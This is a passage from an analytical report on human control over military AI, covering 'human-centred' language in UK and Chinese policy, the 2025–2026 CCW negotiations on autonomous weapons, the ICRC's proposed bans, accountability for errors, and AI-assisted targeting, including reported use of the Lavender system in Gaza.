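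In a footnote, the ministry defines "users" broadly enough to include anyone "affected by the system". Read literally, this definition would require a design team to include enemy soldiers in its trials. In practice, these requirements are about service personnel, and their purpose is good performance. An army could meet all of them and still use the resulting system in an unlawful attack.

### China's "people-centred" military AI

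The Chinese phrase is 以人为本, literally "to take people as the root". The Communist Party revived this old expression under Hu Jintao, who made it the core of his "scientific outlook on development", which partly explains why it often appears near the word "development". The English text of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls on countries to "put people's well-being front and center", probably a translation of the same phrase.

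By 2025 the wording had become a slogan. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, advocates a "people-centered approach in military applications of AI". The Chinese government's original, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses 以人为本的军事人工智能, or "people-centred military AI". The phrase therefore describes the technology itself in Chinese, but an approach to using it in English. The Chinese text also asks for equal weight on "development and security", which the English reverses to "security and development", but little should be read into the order, since both versions say "equal".

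"People-centered" can also mislead because it is the usual English translation of Xi Jinping's slogan 以人民为中心, in which 人民 means "the people" as a political body. The military text uses only 人, which means a person or human beings in general. "Human-centred" would be an equally good translation, and the Chinese words themselves don't put the nation above the individual.

China's use of the phrase is also less distinctive than its reputation suggests. Under the heading "people-centered", its Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked states in 2025 to treat humans as ultimately responsible, keep weapon systems under human control, and respect human dignity and human rights. These points combine protection of people with human command. The reference to human rights goes further than India will accept in war.

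The text surrounding 以人为本 links it to sovereignty and development. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, the goal in the clause on 以人为本 is the common well-being of humanity, and under the next clause, AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty. A month later, China's defence ministry opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other states' sovereignty and territory, then offered to work with others on the basis of 以人为本. The 2021 paper also opposes "man-made barriers" in science and defends every country's right to technological progress.

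Together, these texts call on strong states not to use AI to dominate weaker ones and not to withhold the technology from them. Both requests protect states, and they can conflict with protecting individuals. For example, if a government refused to sell targeting software to an army that bombs its own towns, the refusal would spare civilians, but Beijing could call it a barrier to technological progress.

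Chinese officials sometimes use terms other than "human-centred" when they want to stress human control. In March 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry answered a question about American military use of AI under the headline 由人主导, "led by people", officially translated as "Human Primacy". He warned against letting algorithms hold power over life and death, and against using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. He was therefore arguing both about who decides within an army and about which wars are just.

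### A tool that saves lives and leaves little to decide

Suppose an army plans 100 strikes in a city. Its planners choose the time, munition and aim point for each one, and expect 60 civilian deaths in total. The army then buys software that makes better choices, and expected deaths fall to 40. For each strike, an officer has 30 seconds to accept or reject the software's plan. The software gives no reasons, and on average the results get worse when officers overrule it.

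Someone who cares mainly about protection should probably want the tool, because it saves 20 lives. An army that owned it and left it unused might even violate its duty to take feasible precautions. The British human-centricity test would probably favour it too. But these conclusions depend on the figures remaining accurate in a city that is new to the software, and on the number of strikes staying the same. If faster planning leads the army to carry out 300 strikes, expected deaths rise to 120, twice as many as before, even though each strike is safer.

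The answer is less certain under the command reading. If a senior commander picked the targets and set the hours and a limit on civilian harm, she may have kept her authority even though the officer at the screen does very little. But if that officer must judge proportionality, he will answer for a decision he could not examine. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rule on accepting systems, he would have good reason to refuse this one.

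A designer concerned with operators would object to the 30 seconds and the missing reasons, because they make the officer unlikely to notice the software's mistakes. She might add explanations, warnings for unusual cases and more time. Each addition slows planning, and if a strike then misses the hour when the street is empty, some of the 20 lives are lost after all. Her analysis might also show that the officer adds nothing at this step and should be removed from it. Operator design can therefore lead to fewer people making decisions, which is the opposite of what the command reading calls for.

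Chinese policy contains the same tension. The Chinese government asked states to balance "legitimate defense development and humanitarian concerns" (2022) and to minimise collateral casualties (2025), while China insists on human control in other texts. China also opposes the use of AI to invade another country, so its judgement would depend partly on whose city it is. The other readings don't distinguish an invader from a defender, and neither does humanitarian law, which binds both sides equally.

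The UK directive tells teams to balance its principles, which it doesn't rank, and accepts that a good result "will look different for each use case". In this case the lives saved matter most, but someone has to check that the software saves them. That takes people with time, information and the authority to stop its use. So in practice the protective reading shares some of the other readings' requirements, but it doesn't require a person to reconsider every strike.

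### The dignity argument

Some opponents of the tool would object even if the figures were perfect, because they argue that a machine should never decide to kill a person. In his 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, the Secretary-General called machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives" politically unacceptable and "morally repugnant".

The argument usually starts from the premise that killing in war is permissible only if whoever decides to take a life recognises the target as an irreplaceable human being with a life of their own. Software can't do this. It processes data such as a shape, a heat signature or a pattern of phone calls, and it can't understand death or feel mercy. A machine that decides to kill someone therefore treats that person as an object, even where a careful soldier would have made the same choice. Several states raised a related concern in their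 submissions, that AI could leave less room for compassion and moral reasoning.

One good objection is that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anyone either, and few people think this further wrongs its victims. Defenders can reply that a gunner chose where to aim, but gunners often know nothing about the people they hit, and soldiers who do see their victims sometimes kill out of panic or hatred. Human decisions preserve only the possibility of mercy, and they do so only some of the time.

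The hardest objection comes from the 20 people the tool would save, who could ask why they should die so that others can be killed in a more dignified way. The best answer is that saving more lives doesn't justify every method. Humanitarian law forbids killing prisoners, for example, even if doing so would shorten a war and save more lives than it took. People disagree on moral grounds about whether a machine's decision to kill belongs in the same category, and better casualty data won't settle that.

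Even for those who accept it, the dignity argument doesn't apply to a system that shoots down missiles, and it hardly applies to the tool above if people choose the targets and software chooses only the hour and the munition. If the software also picked the individuals, and the officer spent his 30 seconds confirming a name, nobody would have considered the person at all. The argument would then count against a decision-support system almost as much as against an autonomous weapon.

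### The charge that the phrase is empty

If "human-centred" can be used both to approve and to condemn the same tool, critics have some reason to call it empty. The Next Web (2021), a technology news site, called China's 2021 position paper "gibberish" and complained, unfairly, that it said nothing about restricting machines that choose and fire on targets autonomously. The paper states that weapon systems "must be under human control" and calls for efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. But it doesn't define control, so it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly violate this requirement.

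The philosopher Jovana Davidovic makes a more careful criticism in a 2025 article summarised by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025). She argues that calls for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" will remain aspirational until policymakers explain why they want humans involved, what kind of involvement they want, and what their policies govern. Her argument applies even more to "human-centred", which doesn't mention control or judgement. The reason for involving humans matters because an army that wants fewer civilian deaths needs different people in different places from one that wants to hold a commander responsible.

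A related criticism is that calling a system "human-centred" lends approval to contested uses. The UK directive partly supports this criticism. In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence said that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, and thought it "much more likely" that any given concept could be made to comply than not. A team could therefore follow the procedure for almost any purpose, including one that much of the public rejects, and describe the result as human-centred. However, the ministry accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, and following the procedure can change a system a great deal during development.

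Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assessed the ministry's progress in adopting responsible practices, but expressly left out the wider impacts of AI, which are the subject of the human-centricity principle.

Supporters of vague wording reasonably reply that it lets rivals agree on something now and ask more of each other later. Some states told the Secretary-General that norms and principles could later become the basis of legal commitments. British policy shows that this can happen within one government, since a general principle from 2022 had become a list of compulsory assessments by 2024.

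The Martens Clause is the best international precedent for "human-centric". Delegates in 1899 could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army, and the clause let them finish the convention. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with the rapid evolution of military technology, but did not derive a ban on nuclear weapons from it. The clause has lasted, but it has settled few cases by itself. "Human-centric" starts from a weaker position because it appears in the preamble of a non-binding resolution.

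### New terms and established law

Vague terms can also do harm if officials use them in place of legal ones. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, argues that new vocabulary can create a parallel framework that weakens existing obligations without states agreeing to change them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, governments used terms such as "pre-emptive self-defence" and "signature strikes" to stretch the law on the use of force. Kgomosotho's main example in military AI is "bias mitigation". Human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, whereas a promise to mitigate bias accepts that some will remain. Kgomosotho cites the British policy of 2022, among other documents.

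The example is slightly overstated. Engineers also use "bias" for errors that have nothing to do with discrimination, such as a classifier mistaking tractors for tanks, and no team can promise to remove all of those. But the general warning is sound, and it also applies to "human-centred". The UK Ministry of Defence asks whether the benefits of an AI system outweigh its negative effects on people. The rule of proportionality allows civilian harm to be weighed only against the military advantage of the particular attack. Savings in money or staff could count as benefits in the ministry's assessment, but they can't justify a civilian death under the law.

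The ministry guarded against this confusion by writing that its principles "do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations". That makes the formal position clear, but in practice staff who have spent weeks on an ethics assessment may still assume that it also resolves the legal question.

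## Human control over weapons that select their own targets

Governments have specified the human role in more detail for autonomous weapons than for any other military use of AI. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and their drafts include practical measures, such as a limit on how long a weapon may search for a target. The resolutions on military AI don't include measures this specific.

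### Limits before launch and control afterwards

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence radars. A crew launches a munition that circles over a fixed area of ten kilometres by ten for up to thirty minutes, looking for vehicles that match a stored profile of a military radar. It dives on the first match, or destroys itself if time runs out. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, works roughly this way. The crew knows what kind of object the munition will attack. But as *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

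The crew and its commander can still control a good deal, mostly before launch. The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists the main limits. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

- Target type: the munition attacks only radar vehicles. This protects civilians only if the software can tell a military radar from, say, a weather service's radar truck.
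- Area: the commander picks land where few civilians live or travel, which takes good intelligence about the whole area and not just one spot.
- Duration: what the commander knew at launch goes out of date. A bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 20 kilometres in half an hour, so it could be far outside the area at launch and beside a radar at the end. In five minutes it covers little more than three.
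- Number of engagements: this munition has one warhead and can attack only once. If the army launches forty together, there may be forty attacks without a new decision, so the limit needs to cover the whole operation.

After launch, a person may be able to watch over a radio link and call off the attack. Under the December draft, states should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. The choice matters because armies often protect their air defences with jamming, and an operator without a link can't call off the attack. A weapon that destroys itself after thirty minutes would satisfy the draft, but it could still hit the bus at minute twenty. Even a working link helps only if the operator notices the problem, and researchers have studied this in experiments.

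The draft also rules out letting the system significantly change its mission, including through machine learning during the flight. For example, a munition that found no radars could not start looking for fuel trucks instead.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude purely formal control, such as pressing a button on cue. Many states and campaigners still use the phrase, but governments have never agreed on a definition.

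The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This differs from the control over the weapon that campaigners want, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then leave the weapon to run. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop.

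Under the 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or break off or prompt the operator for further input. Senior officials must also approve many new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

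The choice between "judgement" and "control" can matter in contracts too. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes how the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to change its terms, which prohibit the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then made an agreement with the Pentagon. As reported, it bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If the relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, this clause may exclude very little, because the directive requires judgement rather than control.

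The expert group in Geneva worked with a compromise between the two phrases. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have banned systems without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the ban was gone, and the text stated instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful, and that states "should" ensure it through the measures above. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had also moved this wording from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move probably suited states that deny existing law requires human control, but it also made the duty look new,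 and several of those states oppose new duties.

Varella reports that at the March 2026 session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected. Pakistan gave the clearest reason at the next session, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate argued that care is a standard of conduct, while control requires the capacity to act. A commander who checks everything before launching the radar munition has taken care, even if nobody could have limited what the munition did after launch.

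The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair proposed reversing the order of the words, to "control and human judgement", and delegations spent hours discussing this. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked him to link "human" to both nouns. In the new phrase, "human" describes only "judgement", and Pakistan warned that readers might take "control" to include a machine controlling itself. Remarks by two other delegates gave grounds for this concern. According to the United Nations transcript, Finland's delegate pointed out that a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack when people no longer can, and Britain's said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a state may need.

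Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase suggested that people must control the system continuously while it runs. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one, which it thought made clear that humans exercise the control. Norway and Belgium regarded "human judgement and control" as already a concession by states that had started from "meaningful human control". UNODA's (2026) list of events for that week includes a discussion with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

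### What the final report left out

The group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday 5 September, but the official date is Friday 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Paragraph 36 of the July draft contained both the requirement for human judgement and control and four measures to carry it out. In the final week, the chair split this material into separate paragraphs on the requirement, the context and the measures. The table compares the December draft with the outcome, as the chair and Human Rights Watch later described it.

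| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | The United States had refused "human control"; Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia supported the new order |
| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" (humanitarian law) | Law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch | The United States proposed the broader of these two versions; Israel preferred the narrower |
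| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference | Israel and China wanted to cut the end of the sentence; the American redraft omitted ethics |
| Design and development | States must apply the rules in "design, development, and use" | No reference to design and development | Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those who weakened the text |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" from it, with an exception for training and countermeasures | No such paragraph | States that rejected "shall", which the chair did not name |
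| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not included, but in the July 2026 draft | No reference | States that did not accept these as agreed legal terms, which the chair did not name |

The chair explained some of the cuts, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. He said he removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Acheson reported that some participants in the January consultations had criticised the paragraph for a different reason, calling its exception for training and countermeasures a loophole.

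The two accounts of the applicable law differ on whether the text can cover human rights law. The American wording, "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", follows the preamble of the CCW. Norway's delegate read it as covering human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. Israel wanted the text to mention only humanitarian law, so that it would not import duties from other bodies of law, but said it could consider the American wording. If Human Rights Watch is right that the final text mentions only humanitarian law, Norway's reading is no longer possible.

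Delegations also disagreed about the measures. The chair's proposal dropped the limit on the number of engagements, on the view that the "scale" of an operation already covers it. Denmark welcomed this. Norway, Nigeria, Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the limit back, and Norway explained that it would require the system to get fresh authorisation after a set number of attacks. Egypt and the ICRC treated all the measures as compulsory for every autonomous weapon. Australia, Canada and Israel saw them as examples from which states could choose according to the circumstances. Norway praised the chair's opening line for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which allowed the group to move on but left the disagreement unresolved.

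### What the main governments want

Austria wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said the report remained well below Austria's expectations and blamed a few delegations for fundamental last-minute changes. Austria believes that humans must always stay in control of these weapons and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. It still wanted to use the report as the basis for negotiations.

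Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that he saw no convincing argument for additional bans or restrictions. He expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in some respects. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Under this position, an army could say that it controls the radar munition because an officer approved its purchase, and other states would have no agreed standard for disputing this.

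China and the United States differ in an unexpected way. China wanted "human judgement and control" back, and argued that control is the core of the matter and that judgement forms part of it. But its delegate objected to the limits on scale, duration and geographical scope, and wanted to keep only the one on target types. He also thought that the paragraph on changes to a mission might force people to control a weapon throughout its flight. The United States refused the phrase "human control" but accepted several of the limits. It described three measures as always necessary under humanitarian law, according to the United Nations transcript:

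- use within a responsible human chain of command;
- an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian casualties;
- measures that limit harm to civilians, such as restrictions on the weapon's area, time and targets.

The American delegation even argued that the chair's text was too weak at one point, because it required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, while the law requires them to do so where necessary. The delegation also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack, though only "to the extent feasible", a condition that the CCW's existing protocols also use. So although the United States rejects "control", it would still limit the use of the radar munition. Those limits would come from the law of attack and American policy, with no separate duty of control that other states could invoke.

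Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation on the last evening, according to another United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that the report creates no new obligations and that the word "must" in it reflects only what already binds each state. For Türkiye, that excludes Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined. Türkiye does not regard "control and human judgement" as a new legal standard or as a requirement for constant direct control, and it does not want the group's work to lead to a binding instrument. The report's authority therefore depends partly on which state is reading it, even though states that wanted a treaty and states that did not have accepted the same paragraphs.

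### The ICRC's proposed bans

The ICRC agrees with the more cautious governments that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It told the expert group that people must instead control the weapon's effects in the particular attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. On this basis, it recommends banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest.

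The second ban proposed in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. This wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ICRC would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning is a military objective only while it does so. By the afternoon it may be carrying civilians again, and a weapon still set to target it would attack them.

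The same reasoning supports the ban on targeting people. A radar vehicle normally remains a military object for the whole thirty minutes, but a soldier gains protection as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It added that police forces, which must meet the stricter standards of human rights law, might adopt such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

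States that consider existing law sufficient can reply that it already forbids attacks on surrendering soldiers, and that a ban would also rule out a future system able to recognise surrender reliably. The ICRC's proposal doesn't depend on such a system being impossible, since police and criminal use would remain a problem even if the recognition worked. But the ban would not cover the radar munition, which kills the crew inside a vehicle just as surely as a weapon that targeted them directly. Anyone who opposes autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, and not because of the risk of error, would have to explain why it matters that the weapon targets the vehicle and not the crew.

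The July draft contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to military objectives by nature. The December draft had come closer to the restriction by limiting autonomous weapons to "military objects". The ICRC still considered the July text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The radar munition under each formula

The report's description of an autonomous weapon covers the munition. On the last evening, the chair recorded the understanding that the description depends on what a system can do, and includes systems that choose their own targets from a class of objects. A munition that could attack only a particular formation that officers had already identified would apparently fall outside the description.

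| Formula | What it requires of the people using the munition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | They understand how it recognises radars, know the area, and set limits that work | Whether someone must be able to recall it during the thirty minutes |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (Directive 3000.09) | A commander judges the use of force; the munition keeps to the intended time and area, or breaks off or asks for input | What level is appropriate; whether anyone watches after launch |
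| "Good faith human judgement and care" (United States, March 2026) | They act honestly and diligently | Whether they have any means of limiting the munition |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December 2025) | A person assesses the legal duties; states should limit targets, time, area and number of attacks, and provide deactivation or self-destruction | How large an area and how long a search; the measures are only recommendations |
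| "Control and human judgement" (September 2026) | They use control and judgement to comply with the law, with measures to support this | Whether a decision at launch is enough; what "control" without "human" includes |
| The ICRC's proposed rules | Its effects are predictable and limited; it attacks radar vehicles, which are military by nature, and does not target people as such | The size of the area and length of the search; what happens if civilians come near a radar |

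All six formulas would probably allow the munition over an empty desert. They are harder to apply if a bus full of refugees stops beside a radar in the twentieth minute. Humanitarian law requires attackers to cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive, but this cannot become apparent to them if nobody is watching.

The delegations disagreed over the chair's proposal, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the expected effects that the use would be lawful. Norway and Pakistan feared that a determination before launch would then be enough, whatever happened afterwards. Ireland wanted people to keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds, and that it contradicts the idea of autonomy.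 Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law requires one.

Singapore's objection is strong for air defence but much weaker for a munition that flies for half an hour. Finland's is harder to answer. A cruise missile can fly for longer than that, and some types cannot be recalled, yet few people think this alone makes them unlawful. The difference is that somebody chose the building the missile will hit and could check what stands next to it, whereas nobody knows where the radar munition will strike, so nobody has checked the place. An army can compensate by keeping a reliable link to the munition, or by choosing an emptier area and a shorter search. Without such a link or tight limits, it is hard to see how the commander has judged proportionality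 for the attack that actually takes place.

The numerical limits in the launch order therefore matter more than the choice among most of these formulas, none of which contains a number. The ICRC told the group that even its preferred measures set no maximum for the area or the time. A universal figure would make little sense, since thirty minutes over open sea is very different from thirty minutes over a suburb. But without one, the army that uses the weapon sets the limits, and outsiders can assess its judgement only if they learn what those limits were.

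### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the munition destroys a weather service's radar truck and kills the two technicians inside. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that there may be nobody to hold responsible. The commander neither chose the truck nor knew it was there, and war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The crew followed a lawful order. The programmers finished their work years earlier and meant no harm, and a court can't try the munition. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that responsibility and accountability can be meaningful only if there is meaningful human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations listed the "erosion of accountability" among the dangers of these weapons.

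Many governments reply that responsibility never leaves the people and states involved. According to the December draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "at all times", and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A state answers for violations by its armed forces even if no individual has committed a crime. The commander may also be at fault for launching the munition if he knew that civilian radar trucks operated in the area, or if he did not find out how often it mistakes such trucks for military targets. A court could examine that decision, and some courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient for certain war crimes. His superiors may be liable if they knew of such attacks and did nothing.

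The law does not hold someone criminally responsible for every civilian death. When a shell goes astray because of a hidden defect, the gunner has committed no crime, and few people conclude that armies should give up artillery. If autonomous weapons caused only accidents of this kind, the argument about accountability would add little to the argument about accuracy.

The reply is right about the law but optimistic about the evidence. To blame the commander, an investigator has to know what limits he set, what he knew about the software, and why the munition mistook a weather truck for a military one. These questions would be easier to answer if the weapon's workings were traceable and explainable, but the group removed that express expectation from the final report. States can still keep records for this purpose, and armies have good reasons to want them.

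Responsibility can also become too diffuse within an organisation. In September, Belgium pointed out that the chair's text allowed a substantial change to a weapon's mission if "a human" authorised it, and that this could be an employee of the manufacturer who has no part in the operation. Belgium wanted the text to specify a person operating the system. An army can avoid much of the problem by naming one officer who approves the target type, area, time and number of attacks, and by keeping a record of that decision. The technicians' families would still not have someone to punish after every error, but they could identify the decision and the officer who made it.

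### The 2026 vote and the Review Conference

In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. In autumn 2026 the committee approved a much more demanding resolution with the support of 163 states. The ICRC, quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), described it as a call to negotiate an instrument. Support stayed almost the same even though the second resolution asked for more, unlike at the REAIM summit in A Coruña. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a state can vote to open negotiations without knowing which limits it will have to accept.

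The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough to open negotiations. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding instrument. They included 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Human Rights Watch. *Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch's account of the previous Review Conference, listed 40 countries in favour of new law, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of such weapons. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing negotiations then. The United States had offered talks on a non-binding code of conduct, but few states supported the idea.

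The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland. The parties therefore agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

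A group of governmental experts now has two years, until 2028, to do this. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status and could propose a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General, however, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. In a statement in A News, the ICRC expressed regret about a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

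The new mandate is stronger than the one from 2021, which gave the parties ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures". They have now agreed that there should be an instrument, and their experts have a consensus text to start from. But Austria warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the issues left over from the group's last week, and the states that objected to the word "negotiate" can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

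Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could adopt the ICRC's two bans without American or Russian consent. The treaty would not bind either country unless it joined, although the mine ban has influenced the behaviour of some states outside it. Russia has already called discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive.

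## Human judgement in AI-assisted targeting

Diplomats in Geneva have spent twelve years discussing weapons that attack without a person's approval. Much of the AI used in recent wars instead proposes a target, and a person approves the strike.

### From data to a proposed target

Suppose the army that was looking for rocket launchers under tarpaulins buys software to find the launch crews across a whole province. By the time an officer sees a proposal from the software, other people have made many of the choices behind it.

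| Step | In the example | What the approving officer can see or change | What others chose earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drones, satellites and intercepts supply video, images and phone records | Usually only the clips attached to the proposal; can ask for another drone flight if a drone is free | Which districts and phones to watch |
| Fusion | Software links a phone, a truck and a farmhouse to one man | The finished link; can ask for the records behind it, if the system keeps them | How close in time and place two records must be to count as a match |
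| Classification or scoring | Software gives the man 87 out of 100 for likely membership of a launch crew | The score, and perhaps the main reasons for it | The training examples, the features that count and the threshold for the list |
| Ranking | Software puts him ninth out of 200 | The order; can take targets out of turn | What makes a target valuable or urgent |
| Pairing with a weapon | Software suggests an aircraft, a bomb and an hour | The options; can change the bomb or the hour, or ask for a new estimate of civilian harm | Which weapons to offer, and the population figures behind the estimate |
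| Approval | The officer accepts, rejects or asks for more information | Everything above, as far as time allows | How many proposals arrive per shift, and how much civilian harm is acceptable |

Even good software can produce a list that is mostly wrong if the threshold is low. Suppose the province has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 belong to launch crews. With a threshold of 80, the software lists 700 crew members and 990 of the 99,000 civilians. It classifies 99% of civilians correctly, but 59% of the people on its list are civilians. With a threshold of 95, it lists 400 crew members and 99 civilians, so about 20% of the list are civilians.

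The officer sees much the same screen in both cases, with a name and a score above the threshold. Whoever set that threshold, perhaps months earlier and under pressure to produce more targets, largely decided how many civilians would be on the list.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, describes military targeting as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. If fusion, scoring and location are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 86% of cases. A wrong link at the fusion step is especially hard to notice afterwards. The phone, the truck and the farmhouse look like three pieces of evidence against the man, but they may all depend on one mistaken match.

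### Minutes per target

The army has twelve officers to review targets, each with eight hours a day for the work, or 96 hours in total. Two legal advisers, with 16 hours a day between them, must also look at every target. The software raises the number of targets proposed each day from the 48 that analysts used to produce to 480.

| | 48 targets a day | 480 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Officer time per target | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
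| Legal adviser's time per target | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Wrong proposals, if 5% are wrong | 2 or 3 a day | 24 a day |

To keep two hours for each target, the army would need 120 officers and 20 legal advisers. Training the advisers takes much longer than installing software.

Spending twelve minutes on a target isn't necessarily careless. The software may already have found the earlier footage that an officer once spent an hour looking for, and a tank in an open field needs less thought than a house. But officers need a way to decide which targets deserve more time. If they use the software's scores, they will look least closely at the mistakes with the highest confidence scores. Faster sorting also doesn't show who is inside a house that no drone has watched.

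### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known allegations about such a system come from the Israeli magazine +972, where the journalist Yuval Abraham described a program called Lavender in April 2024. His sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics each person shared with militants. At one point it had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Fortune (2024) repeated these claims but could not verify them.

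According to the article excerpt republished by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. This check could catch the program's mistakes only when it had listed a woman.

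At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At the hypothetical staff's pace of twelve minutes per name, approving them would take 925 of these days.

The officers also said that the army knew the program was only 90% accurate. If this means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 were not. The number wrongly listed would be higher if "militant" included people whom the law protects. Fortune reported that the dataset contained some civil defence workers, and someone who works for Hamas's civil administration is generally a civilian under humanitarian law.

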